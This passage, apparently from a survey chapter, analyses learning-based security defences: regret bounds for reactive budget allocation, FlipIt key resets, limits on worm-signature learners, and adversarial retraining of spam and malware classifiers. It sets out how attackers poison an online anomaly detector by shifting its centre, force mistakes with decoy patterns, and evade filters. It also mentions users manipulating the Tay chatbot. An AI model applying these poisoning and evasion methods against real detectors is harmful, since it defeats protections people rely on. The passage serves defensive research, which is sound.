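A delay slows learning but doesn't prevent it. Suppose one attack happens each day and comes to light 191 days later. The defender can run 192 copies of Algorithm 1 that take turns, so each copy learns the result of its last round before it plays again. Each copy needs as many rounds as a single copy would without the delay. With two edges and no delay, it took about 435 attacks to guarantee that an attacker's return on attack is at most 10% above what it would be against the best fixed defence. With the delay, it takes about 83,500 attacks,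 or 229 years. This is a worst case, though. If every attack uses the same edge, the defender loses only about the first 190.

Missed attacks do more damage if some are easier to miss than others. Suppose two edges have surface 1, and the defender notices every attack on the noisy edge but only one in ten on the quiet edge. If an attacker uses the quiet edge five times as often as the noisy one, the defender sees on average two noisy attacks for every quiet one, so Algorithm 1 eventually puts nearly all her budget B on the noisy edge. The attacker then pays about B/6 per attack on average, while a defence fixed on the quiet edge would have made him pay 5B/6. More observations don't shrink this gap, because they make the defender more confident in her wrong conclusion that the noisy edge is attacked more often.

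If the defender knew the detection rates, she could correct the error by counting each detected quiet attack ten times. But unnoticed attacks leave her no record, so she can't estimate the rates. The noisy attacks also act as decoys, which is similar to a mild form of poisoning. False alarms cause a similar problem by drawing money to edges nobody is attacking, and a detector that raises fewer of them generally misses more real attacks.

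### FlipIt, a game of stealthy takeover

A defender who can't see attacks can act on a schedule. A company may change its cryptographic keys every month in case someone has stolen them. After a persistent attack on the security company RSA, its laboratory proposed a game called FlipIt in 2012 to study such decisions (Zheng, Shroff and Mohapatra, *When to Reset Your Keys*, 2017).

In FlipIt, a defender and an attacker compete for one resource, such as a key. Either can take control at any moment by making a move, which has a fixed cost, and neither learns who holds the resource until they move. Each player's payoff is the fraction of time in control minus the cost of their moves.

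Suppose the defender resets the key every 10 days and the attacker steals it every 20 days, and neither knows the other's timing. Each theft falls at a random point between two resets, so the attacker keeps the key for 5 days on average and controls it a quarter of the time. If the defender resets it every 5 days, the attacker's share falls to an eighth, but the defender pays for twice as many resets. If a theft costs the attacker more than 2.5 days of control are worth, he now loses money by attacking. A schedule can therefore discourage an attacker even if the defender never detects a theft.

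Zheng and colleagues report that such strategies, with regular moves and a random starting time, are best responses to each other when neither player gets feedback. The defender does much worse if the attacker can see her resets, because he can steal the key again immediately after each one. In a version of the game where he sees them but each theft takes a random time, her best strategy is to reset at regular intervals, and his is to attack immediately or not at all.

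### Learning when to reset

These solutions require the defender to know the attacker's costs and how long a theft takes. Zheng and colleagues drop this requirement. In their model, the attacker starts again as soon as she resets, and his attack in round t succeeds after a random time a_t. The times come from a fixed distribution that she doesn't know. If she resets after x_t days, she loses

f(x_t − a_t) + (cost of a reset),

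where f increases with the time he held the key, and is zero if the reset came first.

For example, suppose each day of attacker control costs her 1 unit, a reset also costs 1 unit, and an attack takes anywhere from 0 to 20 days with equal probability. If she resets every x days, where x is no more than 20, he holds the key for x²/40 days per round on average. Her average cost per day is

x/40 + 1/x,

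which is smallest at x = √40, or about 6.3 days. At that interval she pays about 0.32 a day, compared with 0.55 if she resets every two days and 0.35 if she resets every ten.

When the defender doesn't know the distribution, she learns more from trying a long reset interval than a short one. If the attacker succeeds before the reset, she finds out when, and can work out what her loss would have been in that round with any other interval. If he doesn't, she learns only that all shorter intervals would have been safe too.

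The learning rule uses this fact. It starts with a list of possible intervals and always plays the longest one remaining. After enough rounds, it removes the intervals that look clearly worse than the best, then repeats the process with more rounds to detect smaller differences. With K intervals, its total regret over T rounds, compared with the best regular schedule, is of order log(T(K + 1)) + K. If the interval can be any length within a range, the rule divides the range into about T^(1/3) pieces, and the regret is of order T^(2/3), provided the expected loss changes smoothly with the interval.

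The constants in the bound are large. With 19 intervals between 1 and 10 days, losses on a scale of 0 to 1 and a gap of 0.1 between the best interval and the next best, the bound on total regret after a million rounds can be as high as 900,000, which is hardly better than no guarantee. In simulations with 19 intervals, the rule did considerably better in the long run than two older rules that made less use of the extra information. A variant that removed intervals more aggressively did better still, but Zheng and colleagues could not prove a bound for it.

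Regret of order log T is much smaller than the √T in the 2010 paper, but it requires a stronger assumption. The attack times in each round must be independent and come from a distribution that never changes, so the attacker cannot slow down or speed up to mislead the defender. The defender also needs many compromises to learn from. Zheng and colleagues have in mind a service like Facebook, which reportedly received about 600,000 compromised logins a day and can pool evidence from all its users, whereas a company with one important signing key has no such evidence.

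### One loss that ends the game

The free first attack on each undiscovered edge hardly affects the attacker's average profit in a long game, but it can ruin the organisation.

Suppose ten edges of surface 1 lead to ten targets, each worth 0.04B to the attacker. Losing any of nine targets costs the firm 1 unit, but losing the tenth, say the only copy of its customer records, costs 10,000 units. A planner who doesn't know which target is vital can still protect it by spreading her budget B evenly across the edges. Every attack then costs 0.1B, so an attacker who wants a profit won't attack any of the targets.

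Against Algorithm 1, the same attacker can rob each target once at no cost. By the time the defender knows all ten edges, she too has 0.1B on each, and he stops. By then he has made 0.4B and the firm has lost 10,009 units. If he attacks the targets in random order, he reaches the vital one on the fifth or sixth attack on average, and never later than the tenth.

This barely affects the theorem's result, because the free attacks add only B to the total gap, or a millionth of B a round in a game of a million rounds. The firm's average loss also looks small, at about 0.01 units a round. But if the firm has reserves of 1,000 units, it goes bankrupt by the tenth attack and the other 999,990 rounds never take place. Barth and colleagues concede that reactive approaches are ill-suited to catastrophic attacks because there is no "next round" in which to use what the defender has learned.

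Learning from her own losses wouldn't protect the defender either. If losses can reach 10,000 instead of 1, the standard regret bound is 10,000 times as large, and with ten options it guarantees an average regret of 1 unit only after about 460 million rounds. Even then, the average is small only because many ordinary rounds follow the disastrous one.

A defender who knows which loss would be fatal can protect that target in advance and learn how to defend the rest. In the example, she could keep 5% of her budget permanently on the edge to the customer records and run Algorithm 1 with the other 95%. The attacker would then have to spend at least 0.05B to gain 0.04B from robbing the records. Compared with the best fixed defence, her guarantee worsens by at most 0.05B a round. If she can't tell which loss would be fatal, she must reserve 5% for each of the ten targets, which leaves only half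 her budget for learning.

This protects her only from attackers who care about profit, because every attack in the 2010 model succeeds. A vandal would still pay 0.05B to ruin the firm, so she needs a defence that can stop an attack.

### Combining prevention and response

*Towards High-Resolution Multi-Stage Security Games* proposes a model in which the defender can do this. It represents a network as components joined by links. An attacker who controls one component can use its links to attack neighbouring ones, though each attempt may fail. The two sides take turns, starting with the defender.

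Before the attacker's first move, she can take these proactive steps:

- add spare components;
- use different kinds of hardware and software, so that one flaw doesn't affect everything;
- remove links permanently;
- make components harder to break into;
- install intrusion detectors.

Once the game has begun, the defender can cut links to components she suspects are compromised (islanding), reset components to a safe state, or reconfigure the ones she still controls.

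"Reactive" has a slightly different meaning here. The defender in the 2010 paper reacts to one attack by preparing for the next, but this defender can react while an attack is still under way. She may therefore be able to prevent a fatal loss if the attacker needs several steps to cause it. If he must pass through three components to reach a power plant's controls, and she has an even chance of noticing him at each, he gets through unnoticed one time in eight.

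Cutting the controls off permanently would be safer but would make the plant more awkward to run every day. If this costs 1 unit a day, it comes to 365 a year. Islanding costs nothing until there is an alarm. Suppose there are one attack and two false alarms a year, and each response costs 20 units, or about 60 a year. The defender must add to this one eighth of the damage from a successful attack. If the damage is 1,000 units, islanding costs about 185 a year and is the better choice. If it is 10,000, islanding costs about 1,310 and permanent isolation is much cheaper. The two cost the same when the damage is about 2,400 units.

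Proactive steps can also backfire. Spare components keep a service running when an attacker disables one, but each extra copy of a confidential file gives a thief another place to steal it from. Using several kinds of software helps if the attacker must break into all the components, but hurts if breaking into one is enough, because with more kinds, at least one is more likely to have a flaw.

The chapter doesn't calculate the best combination. If the defender can cut any set of links, a network with 50 links gives her 2^50 choices, about a million billion, in every round. Parts of the problem, such as choosing the best settings for intrusion detectors against a strategic attacker, are already intractable in general. The chapter suggests searching for good policies with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. It also notes that this method would have to work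 when both sides have incomplete information, and that nobody has yet fitted the FlipIt results on resetting into a game with so many other actions. The model describes a defender's real options more fully than the 2010 paper does, but it has no counterpart to Theorem 1.

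## When the defence is itself a learning system

Barth and colleagues proved their theorems about a manager who reallocates a budget, whereas the designer of a spam filter or malware detector reacts to an attack by retraining the model. Researchers in machine learning security have nevertheless cited the 2010 paper in their dispute over whether to retrain after attacks or anticipate them.

### How machine learning security received the result

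Benjamin Rubinstein co-wrote both the 2010 paper and the chapter in which Biggio and colleagues recommend the proactive cycle and, in a footnote, concede the theorem for "certain abstract models".

Biggio and Roli conceded in their 2017 survey that reactive strategies may be more convenient and effective than purely proactive ones in some applications. The reactive strategies they had in mind were detecting new attacks quickly, retraining often and having experts check the classifier's decisions. A designer can also run honeypots, which are services left vulnerable on purpose to collect fresh spam and malware.

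For this claim they cite the 2012 journal version of the 2010 paper, the chapter with the footnote, and their own 2014 article on pattern recognition systems under attack. At least two of the three lead back to the same theorem about budgets, so the evidence that the claim holds for classifiers is weaker than three citations suggest.

Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, argue for combining proactive and reactive defence because they expect every classifier to fail eventually. They compare the problem to guarding a precious artefact, where thicker walls and more locks (proactive) lengthen the time a thief needs, and cameras and alarms (reactive) shorten the time it takes to catch him.

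They summarise the 2010 paper as showing that a reactive system does as well as a proactive one when the defender has no prior information about attackers. This summary is less precise than the theorems, which allow the planner full knowledge of the attacks but require many rounds and a budget that the defender can reallocate freely.

### A regret bound for classifiers

Part of the theory carries over directly. Suppose the options are N candidate spam filters and each round is one message. The learner's loss is the share of the weight on candidates that misjudge the message. By the general bound for multiplicative weights, her average error is at most

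(error rate of the best single candidate) + √(2 ln N / T).

With a million candidates and 100,000 messages, the second term of the bound is about 1.7 percentage points. But if spammers can get past each candidate four times out of ten, the learner can fail just as often and have no regret. The bound also requires the learner to find out afterwards which messages were spam.

### Evasions that never run out

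In the 2010 game, free attacks end once the attacker has used every edge, but a classifier may have so many edges that the attacker never uses them all in practice.

Suppose a spammer can replace each letter of "cheap" with any of three look-alike characters. The word has 4⁵ = 1,024 spellings, of which 1,023 are new to the filter. If the filter scores each spelling as a separate word, each one is a separate edge from the spammer to the inbox. Suppose also that every edge has a surface of 1 and that each of 1,000 attacks uses a different edge.

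The spammer uses each edge only once, so a fixed defence that spends d(e) on an edge costs him d(e) there. However the planner divides her budget B, his total cost is at most B. The learner spends only on edges that spammers have already used and will never use again, so she imposes no cost. The gap between her and the best fixed defence is B over the whole game, or 0.001B a round, which is far less than Theorem 1 allows. Her regret is therefore very low, even though the spammer has incurred no cost. The best fixed defence would have been hardly better, costing him an average of 0.001B a message.

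A better learning rule would not help, because past attacks give no information about which spelling comes next. The designer has to change the edges, which the 2010 model keeps fixed. For example, the filter can convert every look-alike character to the ordinary letter before it scores any words. The 1,023 spellings then become a single edge. The first attack is still free, but Algorithm 1 then puts the whole budget on that edge, and the other 999 attacks cost the attacker B each.

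She can also look for a step that all the attacks share. Suppose every message, however it spells "cheap", sends buyers to the same payment service, and this step is a second edge of surface 1 on every path. The shared edge then appears in every attack, while each spelling appears only once, so Algorithm 1 puts half the budget on the shared edge in round 2, about seven eighths by round 10 and over 99% by round 20. This works only if somebody has recorded the payment service as part of the attack, which for a filter means extracting a feature it didn't use before.

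A human designer can react to an attack by adding features, which Algorithm 1 can't do. The theorem doesn't measure the value of adding features, which may be the more important kind of reaction for a classifier.

### Forcing a signature learner to make mistakes

In the 2010 game, every attack gives the defender accurate information about which edges the attacker used. But a classifier learns from examples that the attacker writes and can design to mislead it.

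Dawn Song, who also co-wrote the 2010 paper, had worked on this problem earlier. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) observed that the first systems to generate worm signatures automatically worked well because all copies of a worm were nearly identical. A signature is a test for malicious data, such as a rule that flags any string of bytes containing two particular patterns.

In *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) then proved limits that apply to every learner of this kind. Suppose the true signature consists of n patterns, all of which must be present. The attacker adds harmless decoy patterns to his worm, so that for each true pattern the learner sees r candidates that look equally likely, which gives rⁿ possible signatures. The learner judges one string at a time and learns the correct answer after each.

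A learner could take a majority vote of all the signatures still possible. Every mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most log₂(rⁿ) = n log₂ r mistakes. Venkataraman and colleagues show that the attacker can force at least this many from any learner that doesn't use randomness. The table gives their bounds, with an example of five patterns and 16 candidates for each.

| Learner | Mistakes the attacker can force | With n = 5 and r = 16 |
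|---|---|---|
| Uses no randomness | n log₂ r | 20 |
| Uses randomness | ½ n log₂ r on average | 10 |
| May never raise a false alarm | n(r − 1) missed attacks | 75 |
| May never miss an attack | rⁿ − 1 false alarms | 1,048,575 |

The numbers in the last two rows are much larger because the learner is not allowed to make one kind of error. If she must never raise a false alarm, she can flag only strings that contain all 80 candidate patterns. Each worm that lacks one decoy gets past her and rules out only that decoy, and there are 75 decoys. If she must never miss an attack, she has to flag every string that fits any of the million possible signatures, and each false alarm may rule out just one of them.

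An operator who insists on no false alarms, as a mail provider might, makes the attacker's work much easier. The limits are weaker when the worm doesn't resemble normal traffic. If at most half of the true patterns appear together in harmless data, the bound for learners that add up weighted features, a common class, falls from 20 mistakes to 4.

These bounds are finite, so the learner eventually finds the signature. But the model favours the learner by assuming that all the labels are correct and that the true signature never changes. Venkataraman and colleagues note that the learner might never converge if the attacker could change the signature. An attacker who can keep writing worms with new signatures can force a new series of mistakes with each one.

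### Poisoning a detector that keeps learning

A detector that updates itself from unverified traffic is easier to mislead because it has no correct labels. Biggio and Roli cite work from 2008 in which attackers sent spam full of ordinary words, so that the filter learned to block legitimate mail. They also describe Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and began to post racist remarks. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours.

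Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far an attacker can shift the centre of a simple detector. The detector represents each web request as a point and flags any request further than a fixed radius from the centre, which is the average of past points. Requests that aren't flagged are added to the average.

The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious request that lies outside the radius. He sends harmless requests that lie just inside it, on the side facing his target. Each one drags the centre a little towards the target, and the radius moves with it. Kloft and Laskov prove that this is the best he can do, and measure his progress D as the distance the centre has moved, in units of the radius. With n points in the detector's memory at the start and i poisoned requests, the result depends on whether the detector forgets:

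- if it keeps all past data, D is at most ln(1 + i/n);
- if it holds the weight of its memory at n points, D = i/n.

Suppose n is 1,000 and the malicious request lies four radii from the centre, so the centre has to move three radii. This takes 3,000 poisoned requests against the detector that forgets and at least 19,000 against the one that keeps everything. For a target ten radii away, the numbers are 9,000 and about eight million. But a detector that never forgets adapts very slowly when legitimate traffic changes, which defeats the purpose of updating it.

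The simplest forgetting rule in their analysis moves the centre 1/n of the way to each new point, so the weight of every older point shrinks by the same factor each time. Barth and colleagues recommend this exponential discounting, but it lets an attacker move the centre at a constant speed if the defender can't verify her data.

The attacker's progress stops if he controls only a share ν of the traffic. Legitimate requests pull the centre back towards its original position, and the pull grows as it moves away. The two forces balance when

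D = ν / (1 − ν).

An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by about 0.05 radii on average, however long he continues. To move it three radii, he needs 75% of the traffic. Both figures depend on the detector continuing to accept legitimate requests, but some may fall outside the radius as the centre moves. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule that restores a safe earlier version of the detector and suspends learning if false alarms exceed a set rate. With a false-alarm limit of 1%, an attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by at most about 0.06 radii.

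They also used 20 kinds of exploit to attack a detector trained on 250 real web requests. Each new point replaced the nearest stored one, a rule they had expected to be harder to poison. The centre still moved in proportion to the number of poisoned requests, at about half the speed that the formula i/n predicts. The attacker supplied all the new data in this test. The much stronger guarantee, D = ν / (1 − ν), requires the defender to know that most of her traffic is honest.

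### Learning robustness from successful attacks

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) gives conditions under which a classifier can learn from attacks alone how to resist evasion, without knowing the perturbation set. An input's perturbation set is the set of altered versions of it that an attacker can make. For a spam message, it might contain every respelling that people can still read.

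In one model of a deployed classifier, the attacker knows the perturbation set and the current classifier. He alters each input in any way the perturbation set allows, and the learner then receives the true label and updates. Every successful attack is a mistake on the altered input, so a learning rule that makes at most M mistakes on any sequence of inputs suffers at most M successful attacks, whatever the perturbation set.

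The smallest possible M is the Littlestone dimension of the class of classifiers she chooses from. This is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best deterministic learner when some classifier in the class is always right. For N classifiers, it is at most log₂ N, by the same majority-vote argument as for signatures.

In the example of the spellings of "cheap", the guarantee depends heavily on the class of filters. If the class contains a filter for every possible list of blocked spellings, its Littlestone dimension is 1,023, and the spammer can succeed once with each spelling without violating the guarantee. If the class contains only filters that treat all the spellings alike, the dimension is 1. The guarantee is useful only after the designer has chosen a good class, which is the redesign needed in the 1,000-edge example.

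Some simple classes have no limit on mistakes. Suppose the filter flags every message that scores above a cutoff. If the cutoff can be any real number, an attacker can always force another mistake by picking a score between the highest known harmless score and the lowest known malicious one. The guard in Balcan and colleagues' counterexample faces a similar series of shrinking intervals. If the cutoff has only 1,000 possible values, the attacker can succeed at most nine times, and Montasser and colleagues prove that the attacker can force about five successes against any learner.

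The real-valued cutoff also shows how much it helps to know the perturbation set in advance. A designer who knows the set can learn a robust classifier from any class that is learnable from ordinary random examples, including real-valued cutoffs. Montasser and colleagues compare her with a designer who doesn't know the set but can submit any classifier and input to a perfect attack oracle, which either confirms that no permitted alteration fools the classifier or returns one that does. The second designer can learn a robust classifier if and only if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, so she can't do it for real-valued cutoffs, whose dimension is infinite. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) also presents this oracle model, with lower bounds on the number of queries.

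Real attack programs miss some alterations that would work. The designer can retrain after every successful attack and release the first classifier that survives enough attempts in a row. Suppose the class allows at most nine successful attacks, so she goes through at most ten classifiers. If she releases the first to survive 530 attempts in a row on fresh inputs, she can be 95% sure that the program will fool it on less than 1% of future inputs. This takes at most about 5,300 attempts.

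This guarantee covers only the attack program she trained against, and only if that program doesn't change. A stronger attack may do far better, and Montasser and colleagues cite work from 2018 in which classifiers trained against a specific attack were easily defeated by a different one. The guarantee for the deployed classifier does cover changing attackers, because the learner keeps reacting. But both guarantees assume that some classifier in the class withstands every attack. Montasser and colleagues leave open how many attacks would succeed without that assumption.

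### The attacker a planner has to guess

A designer who wants robustness before release has to decide what attackers can do. Even with a perfect attack oracle, somebody has to specify its perturbation set. Montasser and colleagues point out that designers often use simple sets, such as all images in which no pixel changes by more than a fixed amount. Designers would rather be robust to every change that the human eye can't see, but nobody has an exact description of that set.

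A wrong guess can lead the designer to choose the wrong classifier. Suppose two filters add up weighted features and both score the same spam message 3.5 above the threshold. Filter A puts a weight of 3 on one feature, while Filter B puts a weight of 1 on each of four features.

- A spammer who can change every feature by up to 1 lowers the score of filter A by 3 and that of filter B by 4, so only A still catches the message.
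- A spammer who can change a single feature by up to 3 lowers the score of A by 9 and that of B by 3, so only B still catches it.

Biggio and Roli describe a general result for linear classifiers, that training against worst-case changes of a given shape is equivalent to adding a particular penalty on the weights. Each penalty amounts to an assumption about what attackers can change, even if the designer chose it for another reason.

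Defences based on game theory require the defender to guess the attacker's aims as well. Biggio and Roli warn that real attackers may not pursue the aims assumed in these models, since security, unlike a board game, has no fixed rules. They suggest using observed attacks to check and improve the models, so their proactive cycle also needs a reactive step.

Sethi and colleagues add that a strong proactive defence can make it harder to recover after an attack. In their example, each input has N binary features, all 1 in legitimate inputs and all 0 in malicious ones. An attacker tries random inputs until one gets through.

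If the classifier accepts only inputs with 1 for all N binary features, a random input gets through with probability 1/2^N, which is 1 in 1,024 for ten features. But the only input that gets through is identical to a legitimate one, so retraining cannot separate the two. The designer then has to find new features and collect new data. If the classifier checks only one of the ten features, half of all random inputs get through, but only one in 512 of those is identical to a legitimate input. The designer can block the others by checking more features. The strict classifier therefore delays the first successful attack for longer but makes recovery harder.

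Sethi and colleagues propose hiding from attackers how much each feature matters to the classifier. An attacker who evades the classifier would probably still differ from legitimate users in some way that the designer can use to retrain it. Unlike the 2010 model, this plan depends partly on secrecy.

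## Experiments that compare reacting with anticipating

Most published experiments on this question test only reacting or only anticipating. One exception is a simulation of border patrols, which gives a learner and a planner the same number of patrols against a smuggler who watches them.

### Patrolling a border

In *Combining online learning and equilibrium computation in security games*, Klíma, Lisý and Kiekintveld (2015) simulated a border with eight zones. In each of 1,000 rounds, a defender patrolled one zone and a smuggler crossed in one. If they chose the same zone, she caught him. Otherwise, she did not learn which zone he had used. Random patrols would catch him 12.5% of the time.

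The smuggler gives each zone a value between 0 and 1, for instance because some terrain is easier to cross, and loses 0.5 if she catches him. He can see where she has patrolled in the past, but not where she will go next. In each round he picks the zone with the highest

(value of the zone) − 0.5 × (share of past rounds in which she patrolled it).

The planner estimates these values before the game, computes the random schedule that works best against a smuggler who knows it, and then keeps to it. Small errors in the estimates can do a lot of damage. Suppose there are only two zones, worth 0.8 and 0.5 to the smuggler. If she patrols the better one 80% of the time, each zone is worth 0.4 to him after allowing for the risk. The standard model assumes he settles ties in her favour, so he uses the better zone and she catches him 80% of the time. If she instead estimates the values at 0.82 and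 0.48, she patrols the better zone 84% of the time, which makes it worth 0.38 to him and the other zone 0.42. He moves to the other zone, where she catches him only 16% of the time.

With eight zones, a planner whose estimates were off by up to 0.1 still did better than random patrols, but did worse when the errors could reach 0.15.

The learner uses EXP3, a version of multiplicative weights for players who see only the result of the option they chose. When she catches a smuggler in a zone, she divides the reward by the probability that she would patrol that zone. A capture in a zone she patrols one time in ten therefore counts as ten, which on average makes up for the nine visits she didn't make. She can make this correction because she knows how often she patrols each zone, whereas a defender whose detectors miss an unknown share of attacks lacks that information. She also spreads 20% of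 her patrols evenly over all the zones to keep learning about each one.

Klíma and colleagues tested four ways of combining the two:

- start the learner with scores that look as if she had already played against the smuggler the planner expects;
- follow the planner's schedule until the learner's estimated results overtake it, and then switch to learning for good;
- move back and forth between the schedule and the learner, using whichever has the better estimated record;
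- do the same with three schedules, each computed from slightly different estimates, as if three experts had advised her.

With errors of up to 0.1, the planner led the learner at first, then fell behind as the smuggler worked out the planner's schedule. The last three mixtures beat both the planner and the learner over the first half of the game, and the mixture with three schedules did best. By the end, all the mixtures were about level with the learner. In a longer game of 10,000 rounds, the mixtures and the learner also finished level, but a planner who knew the smuggler's exact values did better than any of them.

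The planner's advantage disappeared when the smuggler's values changed. Klíma and colleagues ran a version in which those values changed suddenly every 200 rounds and the defender was not told. After the first change, a planner who had started out knowing the smuggler's values exactly did no better than one who had started with errors. The mixtures recovered in fewer than 200 rounds after each change and finished slightly ahead of the pure learner.

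The number of patrols also mattered. In games with 20 zones and errors of up to 0.1, the results were as follows.

| Patrols per round | Planner against learner | Mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The learner caught almost twice as many smugglers | All four did worse than the learner |
| 4 | The planner improved | The third passed the learner after half the game, and the fourth did better still |
| 8 | The planner did better | The third and fourth came close to a planner with exact values |

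With two patrols for 20 zones, a small error in the planner's estimates leaves the smuggler's favourite crossing open. Eight patrols are enough to cover most of the important zones despite such an error. A mixture of planning and learning can also do worse than learning alone if the initial plan is bad enough.

The comparison is fair in that every defender has the same patrols and the smuggler responds to what each of them does, but it is less fair in other ways. The planner gets her estimates free, while a real agency would have to pay analysts for them. Klíma and colleagues tuned the learner's share of random patrols by hand. The smuggler judges each zone by its whole patrol history and never accepts a loss now to mislead the learner. An opponent like the one Deng and colleagues studied, who makes an option look bad and then exploits the learner's avoidance of it, might do much better against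 the learner.

Chen, Ji and Han (2026), in *Lightweight No-Regret Online Learning in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games*, put the planner's calculation inside the learning rule instead of switching between the two. Their defender faces an unknown sequence of attackers and repeatedly computes an optimal schedule from the record of past attackers, with random noise mixed in. Adding noise is a standard way to achieve low regret, because a rule that always chose the best response to the past could otherwise change sharply from one round to the next.

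### Retraining against a simulated attacker

A designer can prepare a classifier for attacks by simulating the arms race with attackers before releasing it. *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016) turned this idea into a procedure called RAD, which works with any learning algorithm. For a spam filter, RAD has four steps.

1. Train the filter on ordinary examples of spam and legitimate mail.
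2. For each spam message, compute the alteration that a simulated spammer would make to get past the current filter.
3. Add any new alterations to the training data, keep all the old ones, and train the filter again.
4. Repeat until the simulated spammer produces nothing new.

The designer would ideally minimise the filter's adversarial risk, which is its loss on legitimate mail plus its loss on spam after the spammer has made his best alteration to each message. Both this risk and the training loss also include a penalty that keeps the filter simple. Minimising the risk directly is hard because every change to the filter changes the spammer's best alterations. RAD instead puts an upper bound on the risk. When the procedure stops, the training data contain the spammer's best alteration of every spam message against the final filter. The training loss therefore includes the whole adversarial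 risk on those messages, plus the loss on the original spam and the older alterations. This extra loss can't be negative, so the adversarial risk on those messages is at most the training loss.

This argument holds only if the simulated spammer is at least as good as the real one. Li and colleagues point out that finding the best alteration is often computationally intractable, and that real attackers may find better ones than an approximate search does. Their search, Coordinate Greedy, picks features of a message at random and changes each in the way that most helps the spammer, who wants a low spam score without altering the message too much. It can get stuck on a mediocre alteration, so they run it from several random starting points. They prove a version of the bound that allows the search to fail occasionally, and report that it rarely failed after a few restarts.

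The experiments tested RAD on e-mails from the company Enron and on images of handwritten digits. On a small version of the e-mail problem, with 30 features, RAD did nearly as well as an earlier method that minimises adversarial risk directly, and ran much faster. The earlier method can't handle many more than 30 features, whereas RAD handled 2,000. Ordinary classifiers did badly when the attacker faced only a small penalty for altering data. Classifiers retrained with RAD kept nearly the same accuracy whatever the penalty, and were never significantly worse than ordinary ones on unaltered data. Retraining usually stopped after 5 to 20 rounds.

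In one test, the designer misjudged how the attacker's costs rise with the size of his changes, but the mistake did little harm. However, this attacker still used the same kind of search as the attacker the designer had trained against.

Li and colleagues also tested the procedure on attacks by people. In an earlier experiment, participants had altered ten spam and phishing e-mails to get them past a filter, and researchers had modelled how they did it. Li and colleagues used this model as the simulated spammer in RAD, and the resulting filter caught more of the participants' actual messages than an ordinary filter did. The participants were much less effective than the automated search, which suggests that automated attacks exaggerate the danger in many settings. A planner who prepares for the strongest possible attacker may therefore be preparing for one who doesn't exist, as in the 2010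 paper's examples of attackers who miss their best options. In these tests, the extra preparation reduced accuracy only slightly. The evidence from people is limited, though, because it comes from only ten e-mails and the participants couldn't respond to the retrained filter.

### Android malware and unrealistic attacks

A simulated attacker may also make changes that no real attacker could make. *SoK* (Vitorino, Praça and Maia, 2023), a review of attacks on network intrusion detection systems, gives the example of an attack that ties up a web server by keeping connections open. Each connection sends a packet every 20 to 30 seconds, and the server closes any connection that stays silent for more than 30 seconds. A program might disguise the traffic by changing the shortest and longest gaps between packets in the traffic's record.

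- Gaps of 22 to 28 seconds keep the connection open, so the attack still works.
- Gaps of 18 to 32 seconds may fool the detector, but the server closes the connection and the attack fails.
- A shortest gap of 26 seconds and a longest of 24 is impossible.

Vitorino and colleagues found that various studies feed altered records straight into a detector without checking that a real network could carry the traffic. Such tests can understate or overstate the detector's security, because it may fail against attacks that could not occur or learn to resist only those attacks.

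*Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (Berger, Dvir and colleagues, 2022) measured how much this matters for detectors of malicious Android apps. It compared retraining a detector on working malicious apps that an attack program had altered with retraining it on imagined attacks. The imagined attacks change the numbers the detector reads, with no check that any app could produce them. They were generated using random noise and a version of Coordinate Greedy, the search from RAD.

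The researchers trained two detectors on about 60,000 harmless and 4,300 malicious apps. Drebin checks which components and commands an app contains, and MaMaDroid looks at how the parts of an app call one another. The researchers then took 40 of the malicious apps, altered them, added the results to the training data and retrained, repeating this several times. For the test, they altered 100 other malicious apps. The table gives the percentage of these that each detector still caught.

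| Detector and test attack | No retraining | Retrained on real altered apps | Retrained on Coordinate Greedy | Retrained on random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, hidden items in the code | 65 | 90 | 80 | 69 |
| Drebin, encrypted text in the code | 80 | 92 | 78 | 85 |
| Drebin, hidden permission requests | 42 | 88 | 53 | 55 |
| Drebin, random subset of requests hidden | 47 | 84 | 59 | 53 |
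| MaMaDroid, code moved at random | 0 | 77 | 0 | 0 |
| MaMaDroid, code moved using statistics | 0 | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| MaMaDroid (nearest neighbour), code moved at random | 0 | 80 | 0 | 41 |
| MaMaDroid (nearest neighbour), code moved using statistics | 0 | 96 | 0 | 41 |

The last two rows come from a version of MaMaDroid, reported in an appendix by Berger and colleagues, that classifies an app by the most similar app in its training data. Another version there, which uses the three most similar apps, did about as well after retraining on random noise. In the main version, neither kind of imagined attack helped. The gaps are smaller for Drebin, especially when the attack changes only the code. With 100 test apps, a difference of two or three points could easily be chance, but the gaps of 25 points or more could not.

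Retraining on simulated attacks sometimes made a detector worse. A neural-network version of Drebin, an Android malware detector, caught 61% of apps with hidden permission requests. After retraining on attacks generated by the Coordinate Greedy algorithm, it caught 50%. Retraining on real altered apps raised the figure to 88%.

Berger and colleagues produced the 40 retraining apps themselves, using the same attack program as in the test, rather than collecting them from attacks on a deployed detector. These figures are therefore weaker evidence for reacting than they appear. A planner who guessed the attack correctly could have made the same apps in advance and got the same result. The study measures how much accurate examples help, whether they come from observation or from a good guess.

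The experiment does suggest how quickly a defender could recover after an attack. Berger and colleagues chose only 40 apps for retraining because a real defender would have few examples, and that was enough to raise MaMaDroid's detection rate from 0 to 77% or 96%. But this assumes the attacker keeps using the same trick. The attack programs were designed with knowledge of which features the detector uses, but had no access to the detector itself, so they couldn't adapt to the retraining.

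Berger and colleagues also tested each retrained detector against attacks it hadn't trained on. Retraining Drebin on hidden permission requests improved its detection of the two code attacks by 15 and 9 points. But retraining it on encrypted text gave it no protection against apps that hide a random subset of their permission requests. When the neural-network version was retrained on either code attack, its detection rate for apps with hidden requests fell by 7 points. A defender who reacts to one attack can therefore become more vulnerable to another, much as happens when Algorithm 1 takes budget from an edge that hasn't been attacked for a while.

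### One jailbreak and a thousand variants

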